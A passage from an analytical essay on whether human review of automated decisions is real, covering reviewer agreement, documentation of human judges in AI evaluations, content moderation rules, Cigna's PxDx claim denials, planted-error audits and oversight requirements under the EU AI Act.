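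The auditor could learn more about a single case by giving the reviewer the same file again with the gap removed, much as Dhami repeated cases under new names. If the reviewer now approves it, the gap may have decided the case. But the reviewer may recognise the file or be inconsistent, as most of the magistrates were, so one changed answer is weak evidence. Few reviewers would have the patience to judge the same file 50 times.

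### Discrimination by people and by software

An auditor can test software as many times as needed, submitting the same application with and without a gap, or with a different name, to see whether the rating changes. This is one reason to think algorithms could make discrimination easier to detect, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*.

Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein see the regulation of discrimination as mainly a problem of working out what caused a disparity. If a company hires few women, the cause may be differences between the applicants or the way the company chooses. Investigators depend largely on managers' own accounts of their choices, which may be dishonest or mistaken. If an algorithm ranks the applicants, investigators can examine which outcome its builders set it to predict, what information they gave it,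 and which past cases they trained it on. For example, a tool that predicts the ratings earlier managers gave may reproduce those managers' prejudices, while one that predicts later sales figures may not.

The argument holds only if someone keeps the data, the successive versions of the algorithm and a record of the builders' choices, and lets investigators see them. The four authors also deny that algorithms are objective. Past discrimination can distort the data, and they consider the people who build an algorithm its "Achilles' heel", so regulating algorithms partly means regulating the people who build them.

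Human oversight complicates this further, because a manager may treat gaps unfairly even if the tool rating the applicants does not. An audit of the tool alone would miss the problem. To find it, an auditor would have to compare the tool's recommendations with the manager's decisions, separately for applicants with and without gaps. That requires a record of both, and logs kept under the AI Act may not include the manager's decisions.

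### Do people hold AI to a higher standard?

If people often cannot say what decided a case, it may seem unfair to demand this of AI systems. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that automated decisions have to meet an unrealistically high standard, possibly because critics overestimate how transparent people are. They argue that AI is in some respects little worse than people, or even better, though they do not dismiss transparency.

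Psychologists have since offered an explanation for this attitude. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, summarises work by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, who point out that judges, recruiters and doctors do not have to explain every decision. The researchers think people object more to algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, rejects the argument of Zerilli and colleagues that, since opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, it is a mistake to want more transparency from them. According to Hill, people worry that AI is opaque in a very different way from humans. An employer knows from experience that managers get tired or favour people like themselves, and can look out for it, but may never think to check whether a tool marks applicants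 down for being in a noisy room.

The evidence on self-report gives the first premise only partial support. Morris and colleagues' participants knew a good deal about their own choices, while Dhami's magistrates apparently knew less. AI systems can sometimes report on themselves too. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes language models trained to choose between options, such as flats or loans, using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The models could then state those weights fairly accurately. The paper builds on Binder and colleagues' finding that a model trained to predict its own answers did so better than other models could, much as Morris and colleagues' participants did better than their observers. Reports from both people and models still need to be checked.

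The second premise is weaker. Two decision-makers can be equally opaque and both need more scrutiny. There are also good reasons to hold software to a higher standard. One biased manager affects the applicants to one firm, while a supplier may sell the same biased tool to hundreds of firms. An auditor can also test software repeatedly and easily, which makes the higher standard easier to meet. Günther and Kasirzadeh also defend a double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, though only for certain kinds of situation.

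Even so, Zerilli and colleagues identify a weakness in rules that rely on human review. These rules often treat human involvement as the remedy for an opaque machine. If nobody examines how the human decides, the applicant has exchanged the machine's opaque decision for a human one that is also opaque and harder to test.

### Reasons as commitments

All of this assumes that a reason should describe what caused the decision. The American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, in *Giving Reasons* (1995), suggests that a reason can also serve as a commitment, because it is more general than the decision it supports. If a manager rejects someone because "the applicant has never planned shifts", that reason applies to everyone else who has never planned shifts. By giving it, the manager commits to treating those people the same way, or at least to explaining any exception. The commitment holds even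 if the manager was really put off by the applicant's accent.

Outsiders can evaluate a reason of this kind without knowing what the manager was thinking. They can check it against the video, ask whether the criterion is relevant to the job, and look for other people the manager invited who lacked that experience. If they find a dozen, the manager needs to explain the inconsistency. An applicant who knows the reason can also contest it, whether or not having to write it affected the decision.

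Most of these checks don't work on a vague reason such as "not the right fit", because it commits the manager to almost nothing. A precise reason can also mislead if the manager looks for faults selectively. Suppose the manager checks for missing experience only when an applicant has a foreign accent. Each rejection then cites a true and relevant fact. Applicants whom the manager invited lacked the experience too, but an auditor will miss this inconsistency if nobody recorded it in their files.

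A justification may also leave the legal question unresolved. A claim of direct discrimination may depend on whether the applicant's sex or race influenced the manager, and a good reason for rejecting the applicant does not rule that out. The same is true when an English judge asks whether an official relied on something irrelevant. In such cases, a pattern in past decisions, or the reviewer's first view, recorded before the rating appeared, can be better evidence than the stated reason.

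But even when a reviewer's stated criterion doesn't describe how they decided, an employer can still treat it as a commitment. The reviewer in the worked example said that employment gaps do not matter. The employer cannot tell which of the 58 rejected applicants lost out because of a gap, but it can have somebody else reconsider all 58 files with the employment dates removed.

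## Can criteria be written so that different reviewers decide alike?

An employer that holds reviewers to their stated criteria also needs them to interpret those criteria the same way. Otherwise an applicant's chances depend on which manager reviews the file. Better wording can reduce disagreement between reviewers, but some of that disagreement has little to do with wording.

### Rules and standards

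Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance which facts decide a case, as a speed limit does. A standard names a quality, such as driving safely, and leaves somebody to work out what it requires in each case. An employer could give its hiring managers the same instruction in either form:

- *Rule:* "Ignore the rating if the transcription software marks more than 20% of the applicant's words as uncertain."
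- *Standard:* "Ignore the rating if the transcript does not fairly represent what the applicant said."

Any two managers who follow the rule will reach the same result, and an auditor can check thousands of files with one database query. But the software might turn "40 drivers" into "four drivers" and mark hardly any words as uncertain, so the rule would give the manager no reason to ignore a rating based on a serious mistake. If another applicant mumbled a lot between clear answers, the manager would have to ignore a sound rating. A manager who applies the standard can get both cases right by watching the video, but the auditor has to watch it too to check the decision, and might reasonably disagree.

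The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that rules usually take more effort to write than standards but less to apply. A rule is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. An employer with 10,000 applications a year will see enough bad transcripts to test whether 20% is the right threshold. A committee that decides twice a year whether to release an AI model has far fewer cases to learn from, and the next model may pose a risk that nobody considered when writing the threshold.

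Some criteria look like rules but still require judgement. "At least two years of relevant experience" contains an exact number, but managers can disagree about which experience is relevant.

### Tacit knowledge

Adding detail to a standard helps only if someone can supply the detail. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for skilled judgement that its holder cannot fully state. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave the example of recognising a face. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd but cannot explain how.

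An experienced manager may similarly notice that an applicant is reciting a rehearsed answer, but be unable to describe the signs well enough for a beginner to use them. The judgement may still be correct, and the manager has not necessarily misreported a reason the way people did in the choice blindness experiments.

Even researchers who want better records have trouble writing criteria that lead different reviewers to the same decision. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) rated how complex experiments were for participants. They discussed their disagreements because it seemed impossible to write rules that would cover them all.

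Organisations can pass on some tacit knowledge through practice, by having new reviewers judge old cases, compare their decisions with those of experienced colleagues and discuss the differences. A role record can include these training cases and the experienced reviewers' decisions, even if nobody can put the skill into words.

But a prejudiced manager might also say "I know a good applicant when I see one". If the manager has a real skill, it should show in results such as how well the people hired against the tool's advice do the job. This evidence is incomplete, because the employer never finds out how the rejected applicants would have done.

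### Agreement beyond chance

To find out whether reviewers apply criteria alike, an employer can give two of them the same cases and count how often they agree. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two reviewers who approve nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the files. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

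Expected agreement is how often the reviewers would agree by chance if each kept their own overall approval rate but decided independently of the other. Kappa is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose that reviewers A and B each judge the same 100 applicants:

| | B approves | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A approves | 70 | 10 | 80 |
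| A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 70 + 10 = 80 cases, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each approves 80% of applicants. By chance, both would approve 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the cases and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so expected agreement is 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

The reviewers' 80% agreement rate is only about three-eighths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The rejections are more worrying, because B would have approved half of the 20 applicants A rejected.

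Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. If the reviewers had both approved 40 applicants, both rejected 40 and disagreed on the other 20, with each approving 10 of them, they would still have agreed on 80%, but expected agreement would be 0.50 and kappa 0.60. An employer should therefore be careful about comparing kappa between a job for which most applicants are suitable and one for which few are.

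Agreement can be modest even on questions that seem factual. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, studied whether research papers reported certain details, such as how many people had judged an AI system's output. They trained three contributors for three weeks, then compared the contributors' answers with the answers the two lead authors had agreed on. On yes-or-no questions, the answers matched 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. The contributors only had to say whether a paper gave any information on a point, not whether it gave enough. The comparison covered just five papers, so the figures are rough.

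A high kappa does not prove that the criteria are right. Two managers who reject everyone with a gap in their employment history will agree perfectly, and both may be treating people unfairly. They will also agree if both follow the tool's rating, so an employer should compare the views they recorded before seeing the rating.

Reviewers can also share a limitation that none of them notices. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people 960 questions about images. Even when participants saw the question first and could look for as long as they liked, the majority answer was wrong on dozens of questions that AI models got right. Many of these involved small details in large pictures, which people may have been unable to see on the screen. More participants with the same screen would probably have made the same mistakes.

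Mei and colleagues point out that a low kappa may mean either that the instructions are unclear or that reasonable people differ on the question. Rewriting the instructions helps only in the first case.

### How AI researchers document human judges

AI researchers often ask people to judge a system's output, for example by rating how well it summarises an article. Many treat these judgements as the standard for checking automatic measures, so one might expect careful records of who judged what, and how.

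The ReproHum project tested this by trying to repeat such studies in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. Belz and colleagues found 116 suitable papers from 2018 to 2022. They excluded studies that needed highly specialised judges, such as doctors, or would have cost more than about $2,000 in payments. Fewer than 5% of the 116 could be repeated from public information alone. About half did not make clear how many people had taken part.

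The researchers then emailed each paper's authors. They received replies for 39% of the 116 papers and in the end had enough information on 15, or 13%. Authors who could not help most often said that they had changed jobs and nobody had kept the files. The researchers selected six experiments to repeat and found flaws in five. Some authors who never replied may have had good records, but an outsider could not have used them.

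More recent papers still omit many details of their human judging. Mei and colleagues checked 284 papers, mostly from 2024 and 2025, for 20 details needed to repeat or interpret the judging. The median paper reported seven, and none reported all 20. Only about half included the guidelines the judges followed. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether two judges disagreed about the text or about the meaning of a criterion such as "coherent".

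ReproHum's partners eventually reran some experiments, after obtaining the missing details or agreeing on substitutes. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) compares the results. In one experiment, two judges answered yes or no to whether each definition of a scientific term contained an error. In the original, both judges found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the definitions from three AI systems. In the rerun, with two new judges, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, which moved the first system from best to worst.

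In another experiment, judges chose which of two rewordings was closer in meaning to a sentence. Two teams reran it with about 120 judges each, and both reruns ranked the four systems in the same order as the original. Across 26 experiments, results tended to repeat better with more judges and fewer possible answers. Of the two experiments that repeated worst, one had people count redundancies and the other had them count contradicted facts.

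Counting redundancies required judgement, as choosing the closer meaning did, because the judges first had to decide what counted as a redundancy. Asking for a number did not make those decisions uniform. The good results from large groups offer limited reassurance to an individual applicant, because most applicants get only one reviewer, and an average over 120 people can be stable even if any two of them often disagree.

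How well people judge also depends on the conditions. Kang and colleagues found that people answered 67% of questions correctly when they glimpsed the image for 80 milliseconds before seeing the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could take their time. Thirteen of 20 AI models beat the first group, but only six beat the second. Developers use such human scores, known as baselines, to judge whether a model performs better than people. Yet of 101 reports on tests of this kind, 52 had no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for the people who took the test.

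In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues published *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. Their checklist covers designing the baseline, recruiting participants, running the test, analysing the results and documenting the work. They applied it to 115 earlier baselines and concluded that the methods were generally not rigorous or well documented enough to support claims that a model outperforms humans.

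*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. A developer without a human baseline has to explain why.

These checklists are useful because most of their items are easy to report and impossible to reconstruct later. But Mei and colleagues note that authors usually fill in such forms themselves and that hardly anybody checks the answers. Even a complete checklist shows only that others could repeat the judging, not that they would reach the same result.

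### Experts judging safety research

Reviewers who decide which research to fund or which model to release can rarely look up the right answer afterwards. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far experts agree on such a task. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal received scores from four of them on a written rubric, where 1 meant that it resembled typical language model output and 5 that it resembled the work of a full-time safety researcher.

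At first the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To test whether this helped, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two who had not been in the discussion. Agreement was 68% where the researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, but 49% across all levels of confidence, no better than before. Discussion helped only when the less confident preferences, which were the great majority, were discarded.

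The final benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals that a strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would rank the proposals in a pair the same way 77% of the time. In many pairs, no other researcher had scored both proposals, so the team took a score for each from the researchers in the other discussion group and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%. Both figures describe fairly clear cases, and on ordinary proposals the same experts with the same rubric did little better than chance.

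The recorded discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found it confusing, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Only 5% came from uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer the question that prompted it, which a clearer rubric could resolve. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. A rubric could settle this by setting the weights, but someone would have to justify them. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about the world, such as whether a technique would work on future AI systems, and rewording the rubric would not resolve those disagreements.

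A clear instruction does not guarantee that a reviewer will follow it. The rubric told reviewers not to focus on how well a proposal answered its prompt. Baig and colleagues gave AI models the same rubric. When both proposals came from the same prompt, the models' explanations suggested that the prompt had driven 42% of their choices. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time.

These results give a committee deciding whether to release a model a reason to record each member's view and confidence before discussion. Otherwise, a unanimous decision could hide the fact that members initially agreed no more than they would by chance. The study covered only ten researchers and one kind of proposal, so it can't show how much release committees disagree, but they also have to forecast how AI systems will behave.

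### Content moderation

The longest written criteria for reviewers probably belong to social media companies, which employ people to decide whether posts break their rules. According to the legal scholar Kate Klonick in *The New Governors* (2018), Facebook's early moderators worked from about a page of guidance, which essentially told them to remove whatever made them feel bad. This standard worked tolerably while the moderators were a small team with similar backgrounds who sat together. As the volume of posts grew and the company hired moderators around the world, it replaced the standard with detailed rules. By 2018 The New York Times had obtained more than 1,400 pages of these rules, scattered across presentations and spreadsheets.

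The detailed rules produced mistakes of their own. In 2017 ProPublica published a Facebook training slide showing that, of female drivers, black children and white men, the hate speech policy protected only white men. The policy protected race and sex, but a group lost protection if its description also included an unprotected characteristic, such as age or occupation. Two moderators could apply this rule identically, with a perfect kappa, and both remove an attack on white men while leaving up the same attack on black children.

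A company can respond to such a case by adding an exception, but each exception gives moderators more to remember and makes it easier for two of them to rely on different parts of the rules. Some knowledge can't be written into the rules. Whether a word is an insult or a friendly joke may depend on the dialect and who is speaking, and a fluent speaker often hears the difference at once without being able to define it.

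Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months how many people moderate content in each official EU language. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, language skills, training and support. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses these figures to show that, on some smaller platforms, millions of EU users have no moderator who works in their national language, something outsiders could hardly have established before the Act.

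Independent auditors have to check the largest platforms every year. In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) examined the first 19 audit reports and found that almost half of the very large platforms had not fully met the disclosure requirements on moderators. X's auditors noted that the company "declined to engage in a live discussion on qualifications and linguistic expertise". Booking.com had not disclosed its moderators' qualifications.

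*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) found that inconsistent formats also made platforms' transparency reports hard to compare. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), platforms must now use a common machine-readable template, and the first reports in that format appeared in early 2026.

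These disclosures resemble a role record for the whole workforce. They describe the moderators but do not show whether two of them would treat the same post alike. The Act requires platforms to publish accuracy figures for each language, but only for automated moderation. The nearest equivalent for human moderators is the number of decisions that a platform reverses after complaints, which leaves out decisions nobody complained about. Platforms could measure consistency cheaply by having two moderators judge the same random sample of posts in each language, and then publish the kappa.

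### Room for judgement

Research on prediction gives employers a good reason to prefer rules. In a 2000 review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and psychology, William Grove and colleagues found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts who combined the information in their heads. Experts clearly did better in only a small minority of studies. Formulas have the advantage of giving the same answer to the same facts every time, which most magistrates in the bail study failed to do.

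The psychologist Paul Meehl, who began this line of research in the 1950s, also gave the best-known example of its limits. A formula might correctly predict that a certain professor goes to the cinema on most Friday evenings, but someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to appear in the data. Human reviewers are most useful in cases like this, so a rule that forbids any departure from the rating would remove much of their value. But people see exceptions too readily. Managers allowed to depart from a rule whenever a case feels special can end up less accurate than the rule, and may make exceptions mainly for applicants who resemble them.

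An employer can allow exceptions and still keep them checkable. It could keep the 20% rule for poor transcripts and add: "You may also ignore the rating if an error changes the meaning of an answer. Note which answer, and what the applicant actually said." The manager who hears "40 drivers" can then correct the mistake, and an auditor needs to watch only a few seconds of video to confirm the correction. If managers keep reporting errors in numbers, the employer can add a rule requiring them to check every number against the recording.

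Asking for a precise reason works when the reviewer can point to something specific. A manager who thinks an applicant's video answer sounds rehearsed may have nothing to point to, and having to give a reason would encourage the manager to invent one or ignore a sound impression. The employer could instead let the manager write "sounds rehearsed, cannot say why" and ask a second manager to watch the video without seeing the note. If the second manager has the same impression, it is less likely to be a personal whim, although both might be reacting to the applicant's accent.

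## Can records tell real review from routine approval?

A second manager's opinion of a video is useful only if that manager watched it. The employer usually cannot tell, because someone who skipped the video can fill in the same form. The evidence about the American health insurer Cigna is unusually direct, because journalists obtained internal records of how fast its doctors worked.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

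In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") at the health insurer Cigna. Cigna keeps a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Former Cigna doctors said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One of them said it took ten seconds to submit 50.

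According to the internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that average, they could have reviewed only a tiny minority of the claims carefully. Spending 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims takes 100 hours in total. If a proper review takes one minute, the doctors could have properly reviewed at most 6,000 claims, or 2%, even if they spent no time on the others.

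The reporters also saw a spreadsheet of how many PxDx cases each director handled, which allows a check independent of the 1.2-second figure. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had 9.5 seconds per claim. This assumes the spreadsheet counts denials, as former Cigna doctors told the reporters. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

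Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, that its doctors examine claims before rejecting them, and that nobody goes without care because the review comes after the treatment. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but offered no other. It also said that directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

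This defence is partly right, since a doctor can compare two codes with a list quickly, and a fast denial may still be correct. But a doctor who only repeats the software's comparison adds nothing. ProPublica describes a patient, himself a physician, whose $350 blood test confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the medical record and found that the test was justified.

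The original refusal letter gave a decision, a reason and a medical director's signature, so it looked like the result of a review. Few patients find out otherwise. Cigna estimated that only 5% would appeal against a PxDx denial.

In May 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *Congressional Committee, Regulators Question Cigna System That Lets Its Doctors Deny Claims* that the article had led to official inquiries. The patients sued in California that July. Their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors' use of the software met this promise. The judge rejected that reading in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), writing that it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes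 the button".

At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2-second figure, so the order does not establish that the reviews were not real reviews. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. Cigna's records prevented three of the six patients from pursuing their complaints about PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for these three, who had no evidence to the contrary.

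By August 2026, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the directors' reviews were adequate.

### Two offices with the same override rate

Organisations often count overrides as evidence of review, on the assumption that people who sometimes reject the AI's advice must be examining it. Suppose that two offices each receive 10,000 recommendations and override 200 of them. (The figures are invented.)

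| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Overrides | 200 | 200 |
| **Override rate** | **2%** | **2%** |
| Errors the AI made | 200 | 1,000 |
| Errors the reviewers caught | 180 | 150 |
| **Detection rate** | **90%** | **15%** |
| Correct recommendations overridden by mistake | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 40 | 900 |

The detection rate is the number of errors the reviewers caught divided by the number the AI made. Review reduces the share of wrong decisions from 2% to 0.4% in Office A, but only from 10% to 9% in Office B.

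Reviewers in each office approved 9,800 recommendations, of which 20 were wrong in Office A and 850 in Office B. An auditor who checked only the overrides would miss this difference. They would find 90% of the overrides justified in Office A and 75% in Office B, and might think that both offices were doing reasonably well.

An expert can find such errors by re-examining a random sample of approved cases. Among 200 approvals, the expert should find about 17 errors in Office B and at most one or two in Office A. The expert needs more time or skill than the original reviewers, and a way to establish the right answer. A hospital may be able to establish it once a patient's illness has become clear, but an employer cannot for the applicants it rejected.

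### Planting cases with known answers

An organisation can also plant errors. It adds cases with known answers to the normal queue, attaches a wrong recommendation to each and counts how many the reviewers override. Airports test security staff similarly, using software that adds fake images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage.

With 100 planted errors, Office A's reviewers would catch about 90 and Office B's about 15. Even 20 would normally be enough to tell the offices apart, since A would catch about 18 and B about three. But to distinguish reliably between a reviewer who catches 90% of errors and one who catches 80%, the organisation would have to give each of them about 200 planted errors. It also has to include cases with correct recommendations, or a reviewer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

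The most obvious drawback of planted cases is the time they take. At 12 minutes each, as in the case record described earlier, 100 cases take 20 hours to review. Someone also has to write convincing files and stop the resulting decisions before they affect anybody. If an employer lowers a real applicant's rating for the test, it has to make sure the applicant does not receive a rejection because of it.

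Hiring decisions often have no single right answer, so the planted cases need a definite mistake, such as a transcript that turns "40 drivers" into "four drivers". The result then applies to mistakes of that kind, and is only weak evidence of whether managers would notice that a tool gives low ratings to people with foreign accents.

The planted errors should also be about as rare as real ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching pictures for an object missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Office A's AI system normally errs once in 50 cases, so a test in which half the recommendations are wrong would probably make the office's reviewers look better than they are. But an employer that handles 10,000 applications a year and plants an error in one of every hundred will need a year to plant 100.

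### Physicians and a failing AI system

Researchers can plant errors more freely, because no patient depends on the outcome. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) reports the heart-sound experiment mentioned earlier, in which forming a view before seeing the AI's answer did not help. The 48 participants classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four rounds of ten. The researchers told them that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation, but set its answers themselves. Nine of its answers were correct in the first round, six in the second, five in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth round, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound, which was another clue that something was wrong.

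In the first round, the participants' final answers were right 81% of the time, which was worse than if they had always accepted the AI's advice. By the last round, they were right 58% of the time. Half the participants had to judge each recording before they saw the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first judgements did not fall significantly over the four rounds, but the participants' confidence in them did. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

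An override log would have recorded that participants overrode the AI 58% of the time in the last round, where every correct answer was an override. A hospital manager who saw only that figure might admire their independence, although they had accepted wrong advice in the other 42% of cases.

The change in the override rate would have been more useful. The AI made only one error in the first round and 81% of the final answers were correct, so participants overrode it at most 29% of the time. The rate therefore at least doubled during the experiment, though most participants noticed nothing. Someone tracking it weekly could have suspected a fault without knowing any of the correct diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues similarly think that hospitals and developers, using tools that monitor many cases, may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

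Real faults may be subtler than one that makes every answer wrong. The participants also had no patient in front of them and little other clinical information. The rounds always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that successful oversight could be defined as the human and the AI together doing better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the human alone. The participants failed the first test when the AI was reliable and the second when it was not. To apply these definitions, a hospital has to know how well its staff perform without help, and ordinary case records do not show this unless they include the clinician's judgement before seeing the AI's output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, proposes periodically auditing unassisted performance and monitoring how often clinicians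 disagree with the AI.

### Professionals who often ignored the AI

Reviewers can disagree with an AI system often and still let its biases affect decisions. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*. They tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

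The same team describes the design in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 members of the public acted as applicants. To simulate doing a job, they added up numbers for five minutes, and to simulate repaying a loan, they decided how much of a sum of money to give back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "generic" models used the applicants' gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" models did not receive this information. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with a fair model, a generic model or no AI, and could earn more by choosing applicants who had done well.

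Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. Those who used the fair models showed no such preference, while those who used the generic models discriminated against women. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians. The professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic ones might lead them to discriminate.

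Yet the participants did not follow either kind of AI advice very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The team concluded that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A log of their work would have contained many overrides. The researchers found the discrimination by comparing hundreds of people who had received different advice or none, and nobody could have found it in one person's 12 choices.

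An employer can make a rougher comparison by checking whether the share of women among the applicants it invites changes after it introduces a tool. The applicant pool may have changed too, so the result would be weaker than the experiment's. The experiment is also limited, because choosing between strangers based on six facts is much simpler than hiring someone.

In interviews, 13 of the professionals said that they put their employer's interests first and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend such guidance, monitoring of outcomes, and a way for reviewers to justify their overrides. Collecting only these justifications would miss part of the problem, because the harm from the generic models came through recommendations that people accepted.

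### Checklists and tests

A regulator cannot run an experiment like this in every company. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking whether an organisation meets the AI Act's oversight requirements.

The easier way to audit oversight is with a checklist. An auditor checks, for example, whether overseers have had adequate training and a warning that people tend to trust AI too much, and whether there is a stop button. This resembles existing product safety checks and needs little new expertise. But an organisation can truthfully tick every box while its reviewers approve everything without reading it. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's study had received a clear warning, but the generic models still influenced them.

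The alternative is to test the oversight itself. Overseers would monitor a system for a set period while testers measured whether the overseers noticed faulty outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the recommendations that should be overridden. The testers could also compare two arrangements, such as different ways of explaining the AI's output. Langer and colleagues expect such tests to require specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results from one workplace may not apply to another, and it is unclear whether an organisation should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff. Some questions also lack an agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

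Leaving the requirements vague also causes problems. Small firms may avoid AI because they cannot tell whether they comply, and other organisations may later defend almost any arrangement as the best one possible.

Langer and colleagues favour combining the two methods, and suggest that a test could follow when a checklist gives an unclear result. Their short position paper contains no evidence on how well this would work. Waiting for an unclear result seems wrong to me as a general rule, because routine approval can still produce a clear pass. Cigna, for example, employed qualified doctors, had written coverage policies and required a signature. A regulator would do better to test some organisations at random, and others because their records look suspicious. The checklist would still save effort, since a company with no way to stop its system would fail without a test.

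### Which cases reach the reviewer

Reviewers can catch errors only in the outputs they receive, and many organisations send them only a selection. At Cigna, for instance, the software approved matching claims automatically and passed the mismatches to the doctors. Other systems send reviewers the outputs about which the AI seems least certain.

Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows how much can depend on the details of this selection. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, and compared its answers with human coders' labels. Yorke tested eight configurations, which differed, for instance, in whether the instructions included examples or asked for reasoning first. Their accuracy was almost the same, between 68.2% and 70.3%.

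Yorke then applied one rule to all eight configurations, that any answer with a confidence score below 0.99 would go to a human. The rule flagged 41.0% of the answers in one configuration and 0.9% in another. The second was the one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and nearly all its scores were close to one, including those for answers that differed from the human labels. The software may have read the score before the model reached its final answer, so the score may not have measured confidence in that answer.

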